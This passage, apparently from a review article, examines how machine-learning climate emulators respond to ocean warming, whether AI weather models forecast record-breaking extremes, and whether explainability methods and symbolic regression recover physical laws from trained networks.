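The first phase of AIMIP applied this test to eight AI models from six groups. All were trained on ERA5 data from years between 1979 and 2014, though one, DLESyM, also used data up to June 2016. The models then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given observed sea temperatures and sea ice.

Henn and colleagues report that, over the historical period, most of the machine-learning models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, the only physics-based model in the comparison, and slightly smaller errors in their response to El Niño. The comparison favoured the machine-learning models because ERA5 was both their training data and the standard of accuracy, while nobody had tuned CM4 to match it. In *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"*, a referee objects that a single run of a single model provides context but is not a representative benchmark for physics-based models.

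The models disagreed widely when the ocean was 2 or 4 °C warmer. The table leaves out the second NeuralGCM submission, which simulates the same atmosphere as NeuralGCM-HRD but produces its output differently.

| Model | Values used for "sea temperature" over land | Response of the land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | None needed | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the surrounding sea and raised with it | Warms more than the ocean |
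| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Average value, not raised | Warms, but not more than the ocean |
| cBottle-1.3 | Constant 290 K, not raised | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Average value, not raised | Cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | None needed | Cools |

The three models that simulated cooling over land also simulated too little warming in the air over the ocean. Carbon dioxide cannot explain the cooling, because AIMIP's rules excluded it as an input.

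The middle column matters because a map of sea temperatures is blank over land, and many networks need a number in every cell. Four of the models received a constant there, so when the sea warmed, their inputs had an unusually sharp contrast between sea and land. None of the four produced extra warming over land. DLESyM's filled-in values rose with the ocean, which may have helped it get the right answer. But filling cannot be the whole explanation, since ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no filled values and still cooled the land, while the two ArchesWeather models used constants and did not cool it. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must also matter, such as how sensitive each design is to changes over large areas. The referee objects that nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from each cause. Rerunning the four models with land values that rise with the sea would be a good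 start.

The historical run contained a hint of the failure. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 were also the models that fell furthest short of the warming observed in 2015–2024. Counting the two ArchesWeather models as one family and the two NeuralGCMs as another gives six families, so the same three would come out worst in both tests by chance about one time in 20. This is suggestive at best, because the match is easy to notice only after seeing both results. If the pattern holds up, the most recent decade is a more informative test than the average error over the whole record.

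### Rainfall and energy under a warmer ocean

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, warmed the ocean by 2 °C in cBottle, ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM. They compared the results, which covered more than surface temperature, with those from AM4, the physics-based atmosphere model inside CM4.

One basic check is the planet's energy budget. Let $N$ be the sunlight the Earth absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space. In a stable climate, warming must reduce $N$, so that a planet that is too warm loses energy and cools. In cBottle, warming increased $N$, because the planet reflected much less light and so absorbed more extra sunlight than it radiated in extra heat. If the ocean had been free to respond, it would have absorbed more and more energy and warmed without limit.

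Zhang and Merlis then warmed separate patches of the ocean, and cBottle's energy budget was stable. Warming in patches resembles El Niño and similar events in the training data, unlike uniform warming, which heats every patch at once. ACE2-ERA5 had the right sign, but its budget was less stable than AM4's.

The models did much better on rain. Global rainfall increased by about as much as in AM4, where the rate is around 3% per degree. ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM also reproduced a regional pattern known as "wet gets wetter, dry gets drier". Where rainfall $P$ exceeds evaporation $E$, winds must be bringing in the difference as vapour. If the winds stay the same and the air holds about 7% more vapour per degree, this difference grows in proportion:

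$$\Delta(P-E)\approx 0.07\,\Delta T\,(P-E).$$

For 2 °C of warming, wet regions gain 14% more surplus water and dry regions lose 14% more. The two models even reproduced a departure from this simple rule, in which the dry subtropical zones expand towards the poles. (Zhang and Merlis could not check cBottle, which has no evaporation output.)

Some of this success is due to errors that cancel, so a user who checked only the global total would miss them. Heavy tropical rain begins when the column of air above a place holds enough vapour to make a layer of water about 50 mm deep. This threshold should rise in a warmer climate, because warm air needs more vapour to become saturated. It rose by about 10 mm in NeuralGCM, similar to AM4, but by less in the other two models. The smaller rise tends to produce too much rain. However, all three models increased the rain in the most humid air by less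 than AM4 did, which tends to produce too little.

### What the hybrid got right and wrong

NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 overall. It had stronger warming over land, the expected extra warming high above the tropics, and the stronger high-altitude westerly winds that go with it. cBottle and ACE2-ERA5 had none of these. Zhang and Merlis think NeuralGCM did better because it solves the equations of air flow, which tie wind to temperature and limit temperature differences in the upper air. They concede that its training may also have contributed. DLESyM doesn't solve these equations but still got the warming over land right in AIMIP, so they can't be necessary for that result.

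NeuralGCM still made errors in warmer climates, despite its built-in equations. Chen and colleagues ran a version of it for 36 simulated years with the ocean warmed by 2 °C, and again with 4 °C. At 2 °C, the air near the surface warmed by 0.97 °C per degree of ocean warming. At 4 °C, this dropped to 0.75 °C, compared with 1.05 °C in physics-based models. The southern hemisphere's westerly winds shifted towards the equator, whereas in physics-based models they shift towards the pole. AIMIP's NeuralGCM-HRD looked better at 4 °C, but it was a different version trained on different years.

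NeuralGCM also cooled the stratosphere strongly when only the ocean had warmed. In the historical record, the stratosphere cooled while the ocean warmed, but the cooling was mainly caused by rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone. NeuralGCM received neither as an input. Chen and colleagues conclude that its learned part picked up the correlation from ERA5 and that the simulated cooling is probably not physical. A hybrid model can therefore learn a confounded relation in any part that is fitted to data.

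A hybrid model can also be less stable than a purely learned one. In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to run several models under historical conditions from 1979 through 2014. ACE2 ran without problems. Of the two NeuralGCM versions designed to handle rainfall, one completed three runs and the other completed none. An emulator that runs smoothly for decades may still give the less realistic answer about warming.

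### Why some relations carry over

The relations that held up tend to be ones that today's climate already contains examples of. On any day, some places are several degrees warmer than others, and warm air nearly always holds more vapour. ERA5 therefore contains millions of examples of how vapour depends on temperature and how rain depends on vapour. Zhang and Merlis suggest that this is how the models got rainfall roughly right. In the same way, O'Gorman and Dwyer's forest learned about the tropics from the middle latitudes of a warmer world. Beucler and colleagues similarly argue for learning how snow behaves from observations, because the snow at lower altitudes and latitudes today plausibly covers the conditions that places that are colder now will have later.

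A model has no present-day example of a warmer planet's energy budget to learn from. There is only one planet, and its record contains only a few decades of slow warming, during which greenhouse gases also changed. The contrast between land and sea is also hard to learn from local examples, because it depends on heat that travels from a distant ocean to the upper air above the land.

Local relations can also change as the climate warms. In AM4, the amount of vapour needed for heavy rain changed with temperature, so a model that had learned that heavy rain starts at 50 mm of vapour would be wrong in a warmer climate. A rule based on how close the air is to saturation should work better there, because it takes temperature into account. Zhang and Merlis mention efforts to design "climate-invariant" methods, which have worked for parameterizations in idealised simulations. Choosing variables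 that stay reliable across climates requires knowing some physics in advance.

### Persistence and random oceans

Schmidt suggests that emulators trained on ERA5 respond poorly to ocean warming because they learn persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is. This is a good guess for most short forecasts. But when someone suddenly raises the ocean temperature in a simulation, the emulator keeps the atmosphere as it was, whereas a physics-based model would warm it.

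A toy model shows how this could happen without hurting the forecasts. Let $S$ be the ocean's warming above normal and $x_t$ the warming of the air above it. Suppose that in each six-hour step the real air follows

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+0.1\,S,$$

so that it eventually warms by exactly $S$. An emulator has instead learned

$$x_{t+1}=0.95\,x_t+0.025\,S.$$

If the ocean is half a degree warmer than normal and the air has warmed to match, the emulator's next forecast is wrong by about 0.01 °C, too little to notice in a weather forecast. But the emulator's air eventually warms by only half as much as the ocean, so if the ocean is 4 °C warmer, the error is 2 °C. Training on forecasts a few hours or days ahead does very little to correct the eventual warming, the number that matters most for climate.

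In the toy model, the lasting error comes from giving the ocean too little weight, not from persistence alone. With coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05, the air would take about twice as long to warm but would still warm by $S$. Schmidt's account also does not fit cBottle, which generates each state of the atmosphere from the ocean temperature without using the previous state. cBottle therefore has no persistence to learn, but it still failed.

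ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE coupled to a simple ocean, made the opposite mistake. It learned from simulations of settled climates with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times the present level. It correctly simulated a climate at three times the present level, which lies between its training cases. But when Clark and colleagues quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, its atmosphere jumped within about 90 days to the climate of the higher level, although the ocean had hardly begun to warm. In its training data, the carbon dioxide level had always indicated the final climate. It may be more accurate to say that an emulator relies on whatever predictor was dependable in training, which for many weather emulators is the previous state.

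Schmidt reports a possible remedy from a workshop at the Allen Institute. Modellers would run physics-based models with ocean temperatures that vary almost at random across many scales of space and time, and train emulators on the output. Such oceans are physically unrealistic, but they would make yesterday's atmosphere a less reliable guide to today's, so training would have to reward a correct response to the ocean. Results presented at the workshop suggested that this might help emulators separate causes from correlations. The results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet judge the size of the benefit.

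The nearest published evidence is the experiment in which Clark and colleagues randomised carbon dioxide while the ocean warmed at a steady rate. The emulator trained on those runs got the pace of change right after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Versions trained without those runs still responded too fast, even when the developers forced them to conserve energy. But in one of four 1,000-year simulations, the new emulator's stratosphere lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. Clark and colleagues do not yet know why, but their tests suggest that the random training data were not the main cause.

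## Whether AI weather forecasts fail on record-breaking events

A forecast of a record-breaking heatwave, unlike the ocean-warming test, has a real outcome that meteorologists can check within days. A new record is also more extreme than anything in the training data for that place, so forecasting one seems a natural test of extrapolation. Two prominent studies concluded that AI models fail this test. Several later studies, most from October 2026, found that newer AI models forecast records better than physics-based models, and argued that much of the apparent failure came from how the forecasts were scored.

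### The case for failure

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 ERA5 extreme for the same variable, calendar month and land grid cell. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not all separate events.

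Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based HRES. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, which the team interpreted as a sign that the models' forecasts have "an implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. The pattern was the same in 2018. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

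This comparison cannot show that a lack of similar training examples caused the errors. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). From the training data of the AI model FourCastNet, they deleted every sample from 1979–2015 in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above. For a control dataset, they instead deleted a random quarter that contained no such storms. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

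The control networks predicted the strengthening of these storms about as well as networks trained on all the data, though both made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones, so the problem would not have shown up in ordinary scores.

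Their training data still contained equally low pressures outside the tropics, but this did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, whereas storms in the middle latitudes get it from contrasts between warm and cold air. Their patterns of wind and pressure also differ. Sun and colleagues found that wind and pressure were out of balance near the storm centres, but the imbalance was about as bad in the networks that predicted strong storms well, so it probably didn't cause the failure.

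### Why a correct average misses every record

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast, which their training pushes towards the middle of the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argue that this makes the comparison with HRES unfair, because HRES simulates one possible future rather than an average.

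Suppose the best possible forecast of tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The record is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so it falls about 9% of the time. A model that minimises squared error should predict 38 °C, which is too low every time the record falls. The average temperature $Y$ on those days is

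$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Y>40]=38+1.5\,\frac{\varphi(1.33)}{1-\Phi(1.33)}\approx 40.7,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability. The correct forecast is therefore 2.7 °C too low on average when the record falls. On days that beat the record by at least 1 °C it is 3.6 °C too low, and on days that beat it by at least 2 °C it is 4.5 °C too low. So even a perfect forecast of the mean has errors that grow almost linearly with the record margin, and this pattern is not evidence of a cap.

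If forecasts are scored only on record-breaking days, someone who predicts 41 °C every day will beat someone who predicts the correct mean. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

The reply does not apply to the cyclone experiment. All the FourCastNet networks had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms, so only the difference in training data can explain why some of them failed.

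### Misses and false alarms

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues examined how much the choice of score matters. Zhang also led the study that found AI models worse on record-breaking events. The team compared HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022, using the same reference data for all four. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

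| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. It generally had the lowest squared error on days with records. However, it came last at longer lead times on a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A health service that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a deadly heatwave might still prefer HRES.

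A third approach measures how much information a forecast contains. If record heat often follows a GraphCast forecast of 38 °C, that forecast is a useful warning even though 38 °C is below the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on what had followed similar forecasts from that model. On data from 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. This measures potential skill, because the paper fitted the conversion to the data it used for scoring. In the 2022 comparison, the models' forecasts contained roughly equal information about records, except that Pangu-Weather's contained less.

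The forecaster's dilemma does not fully explain HRES's smaller errors on record days. If HRES were just a random draw from the distribution in the example, its forecasts would also average 38 °C on the days when the record fell, and their extra scatter would make its squared error larger than that of the mean. To do better, HRES must either lean towards extremes or contain additional information about when records will fall. Its surplus of heat records supports the first explanation. There is also some evidence for the second. Zhang and colleagues found that HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, when there is least uncertainty to average over. HRES also did better in cases where both models had forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome.

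### Ensemble forecasts of records

An ensemble avoids the problem with averages because it can give a record a probability. One way to score that probability $p$ is the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. In the temperature example, the expected score is

$$0.09\,(1-p)^2+0.91\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=0.09$. Every day counts, so exaggerating the risk doesn't pay.

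Wessel and colleagues used this score to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, for heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

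The share of records above every member is a weaker measure than the Brier score because it also counts only cases in which a record was broken. An ensemble could do well on it by spreading its members widely. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, its share dropped to 9–16%, about the same as the AI models' share, partly because the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Its Brier score improved by only 14%, so the AI models kept their advantage. Still, much of the original 39–45% seems to reflect members that were too similar and too cool, problems that forecasters can partly correct.

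Van Velthoven and colleagues asked what happens further beyond the record. They set thresholds $u$ at the old record and at up to two standard deviations beyond it, measured by how much the local monthly extreme varies between years. Their main score was

$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and the second term is 1 if the actual value $x$ was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. The score covers both how likely and how severe a record is, and it penalises misses and false alarms.

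For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the record itself and 55–62% better at the most extreme threshold. The larger gain is weak evidence of greater skill, because only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed that threshold. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often, and the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 actual cases, three of the four scored worse than the physics-based ensemble. The result for cold is more convincing, because 203 cases passed the equivalent threshold and all four AI models did better on them. WeatherNext 2's score on those cases was about half the physics-based ensemble's, where lower is better.

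Wind was harder for the AI models. ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble at every lead time, however extreme the record. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast beat it at short lead times but were about 5% worse on the most extreme wind records at ten days. GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was worse than the ensemble throughout.

Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same historical data as the single-forecast models. The temperature results are evidence against that prediction, at least when AI ensembles are compared with the physics-based ensemble. Physics World reports that the team is now evaluating AI ensembles itself.

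Wind is also the weak point in cyclone forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. FGN predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared, but its peak winds were too weak. The study took the strongest wind from each ensemble member before averaging, so differences in storm position between members cannot explain the weak winds. The training data may be partly responsible, because peak winds in ERA5 were even weaker.

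### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and another station in the United Arab Emirates received 259.5 mm (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The rainfall was roughly twice the highest in the training data for the region. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS nevertheless forecast the event up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026).

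*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could forecast a record-breaking event. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker events how a stronger one would behave. In translocation, its training data include a comparable event from another region. The paper attributes the Dubai forecasts to translocation, because storms with similar dynamics had occurred elsewhere.

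A global model is trained on data from the whole planet, so an event that is new to one place can resemble events elsewhere in the training data. Many such models scale each input variable using its global mean and spread, so 40 °C enters the network as the same number in London as in Baghdad. The network may still fail to apply what it learned in one place to another, because the inputs also contain clues to location and it could learn separate rules for each region.

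Sun and colleagues also tested this in the cyclone experiment by training some networks without strong cyclones from the western Pacific but with those from other oceans. These networks predicted Category 5 storms in the western Pacific much better than networks trained without any strong tropical cyclones, and they matched the fully trained networks on three of 13 storms. A similar test in the North Atlantic also showed some transfer.

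Translocation, in which a model forecasts an event in one place after training on similar events elsewhere, could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. The record studies define records by place and month, so most of their events probably have counterparts in another place or season. A model that forecasts these events well may still fail on an event with no counterpart anywhere in its training data, as FourCastNet did when that data contained no strong tropical cyclones.

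One experiment, however, suggests that a model can generate extremes missing from its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a generator of artificial storms. Its developers removed 96 cases with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data, and StormGen still produced storms in the excluded range. But the developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and told it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to work out from the weather that such a storm is coming.

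### Reference data and untested events

Even the list of records depends on which reconstruction of the weather researchers use. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state for HRES. Only 317,268 appeared in both. Judged against the operational analysis, the AI ensembles clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble. Judged against ERA5, they had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead but better ones three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land.

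The choice of reference data also affects the original evidence that AI models fail on records. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, although HRES also did better than operational AI models when they compared them on the same data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using forecasts made two days ahead. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own analysis was the reference. For observed wind records, HRES did better with either reference.

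Weather stations offer a partly independent check, because both reconstructions also use their data. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours. But all the ensembles missed many local records, with 50–52% above every member of the AI ensembles and 62–63% above every member of the physics-based one. On this measure, the AI advantage was much smaller than on the grid.

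Both ensemble studies of record-breaking weather cover only 2022, so a few weather patterns may have shaped the results, especially for individual regions. They also cover only temperature and, in one case, wind. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, so a model that forecasts it well may not forecast sudden downpours well. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional errors.

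For events without a counterpart anywhere in the global record, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment that removed strong cyclones from the training data of one older model, FourCastNet. Beucler and colleagues still describe unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation of AI weather models. Wessel and colleagues suggest more experiments that remove extreme events and retrain the models, which could show whether the new ensembles share FourCastNet's weakness. Such tests require a lot of computation because each network has to learn from scratch. Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, which needs relatively little computation, and each copy took about a week on four graphics processors.

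## Reading scientific laws out of trained models

A model can forecast a record heatwave well without explaining why it happened. Researchers sometimes look for an explanation in the trained model, by working out which inputs it relies on or by searching for a formula that matches its predictions. This can fail because the method misdescribes the model, or because the model, though correctly described, doesn't work the way nature does. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, argue that algorithms usually cannot produce an explanation alone, because turning a list of important variables into one requires knowledge of the subject.

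### Importance scores and saliency maps

An importance score measures how much a model relies on one input. Researchers often calculate it by shuffling that input's values across the dataset, which breaks their connection with the outcome, and measuring how much the model's error grows. A saliency map explains a single prediction. It scores every input, such as each cell in a map of ocean temperatures, and shows the scores as colours.

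The simplest saliency method uses the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the change in the output $F$ per unit change in the input $x_i$. Another multiplies the gradient by the input's value:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to an input, and the product of the gradient and the input measures how much that input contributes. Suppose a model predicts that a lake will be $0.6a+0.2b$ degrees warmer than normal, where $a$ and $b$ are how much warmer than normal the air and the inflowing streams are. On a day with $a=0.5$ and $b=4$, the air is more important by sensitivity (0.6 versus 0.2), but the streams are more important by contribution (0.8 °C versus 0.3 °C).

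Other methods estimate contributions in more complicated models. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as normal conditions, to the actual input. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the units in the layer below according to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the inputs.

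All these calculations use only the model and its inputs. If a lake model relies on the number of boats, a perfect explanation method will give boats a high score.

### Two nearly identical predictors

Suppose sunlight $S$ warms a lake, and a solar farm on the shore generates power $P$ that follows the sunlight almost exactly. Both are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The water is $S$ degrees warmer than normal, plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A model can divide the credit in any proportion $w$:

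$$\hat T=wS+(1-w)P.$$

Its mean squared error is

$$1+(1-w)^2\,\text{Var}(S-P)=1+0.02\,(1-w)^2.$$

The true relation, $w=1$, has a typical error of 1.000 °C. A model with $w=0$, which ignores sunlight, has an error of 1.010 °C. So does a model with $w=2$, in which generating more power seems to cool the lake. The difference between $w=1$ and $w=0$ would typically take about 800 independent test days to reach two standard errors. If the predictors were identical, no amount of such data could distinguish the models.

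This is a small case of underspecification. An explanation method could report $w$ and $1-w$ exactly and still mislead a researcher about the lake. The value of $w$ may even depend on how the model was trained, since a common penalty on squared weights pushes them towards an even split. Deleting one predictor and retraining doesn't show which one matters either, because the other takes its place and both look dispensable. A better test is a sunny day when the solar farm is shut for maintenance. The model with $w=0$ would then wrongly predict cold water.

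### Explanations tested against a known answer

Scientists often judge a saliency map by whether it looks physically reasonable, which favours maps that agree with what they already believe. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, instead created a problem with a known answer. They generated a million artificial monthly maps of ocean temperature, each with 458 cells and realistic correlations between them. The outcome to predict was a sum of 458 nonlinear functions, one per cell, so the true contribution of each cell was the value of its function. A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variation in the outcome for the rest.

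In a follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained an image-recognition network to decide whether circular or square frames covered more of a picture. The network was right 99% of the time. The pixels' true contributions were again known, because each frame's pixels count toward its own shape and against the other.

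They also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed exactly the same. This is like converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius. A good explanation should not depend on such a change, but many of the explanations did. The subtraction set the frames' pixels to zero, so methods that multiply by the input's value gave them no credit.

The table shows how closely the maps correlated with the true contributions. The figures for the shapes come from example pictures. Deep SHAP is based on a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

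| Method | Ocean test | Shapes test | Same result after the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable | yes |
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | no |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | no |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 | yes |
| Relevance propagation, positive terms only | wrong signs | 0.1–0.2 | no |
| Relevance propagation, composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 | no |
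| Composite rule, coarser version | not tested | about 0.7 | yes |

The gradient's score of zero is correct as a measure of sensitivity, but it misleads a researcher who reads it as a measure of contribution. Relevance propagation with only positive terms is more misleading. In one ocean example, it showed the whole Atlantic raising the prediction when the Atlantic lowered it.

Even the good scores come from favourable conditions. The test used a million monthly maps, which would take about 83,000 years to observe, and a true function with no interactions between places. When Mamalakis and colleagues replaced the network with a linear regression that explained 65% of the variation, the correlation for input times gradient fell from about 0.8 to 0.55. Input times gradient is exact for a linear model, so the entire shortfall came from the regression.

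The second study also included a more realistic task, counting atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The network was right 62% of the time. The methods produced very different maps of the same prediction, and several were mostly noise. As is usual in research, there was no known answer to check the maps against.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Formulas seem to offer more than maps, because a formula can be compared directly with a known law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new systems, the model's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error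 from assuming that the planet would not move.

The team then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a short formula that fits. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

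where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's and $r$ the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a formula equivalent to

$$F\propto\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\left[1.45+\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)\right].$$

Apart from the oscillating factor in brackets, this force grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier, the opposite of gravity. Four other samples each gave a different formula. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all.

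The errors did not come from the search program, which found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. A fairer objection is that a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so positions alone do not determine the size of the force on it. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned an incorrect law, $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$.

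Kepler could predict planetary positions from ellipses without any concept of gravitational force, so accurate prediction does not require one. The same paper reports a similar result for networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

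### Replies and follow-ups

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test was at fault because fine-tuning overwrote what the network had learned. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal values, to predict the force. Under conditions outside the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to predict.

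They suggest that fine-tuning did so much damage because all its examples had a star of the same mass. This explanation fits the part of the original study that used our solar system, but the strange formulas came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered has a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass, so it isn't Newton's law either, and they call it an approximation.

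A probe also shows only that the network contains information about force, and Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that this doesn't show the network uses it. The two findings are compatible because the network's internal values may contain a good approximation of the force even if further training does not build on it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their most important change was to limit the network to the last two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newtonian motion follows

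$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms describe motion in a straight line, so the network only has to learn the acceleration $\mathbf a$, which is force divided by mass. A linear probe then recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. When the network could use 100 earlier positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

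The networks with the longer history also forecast orbits more accurately, so someone choosing a model by its test error would have picked one that resembled Kepler's geometry rather than Newton's physics.

This shows that design can determine which description a network learns, but it isn't a discovery from data alone. The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two, and they also had to know to look for force. The network did not produce an equation. The sun's mass was the same in every simulation, so the experiment could not show whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

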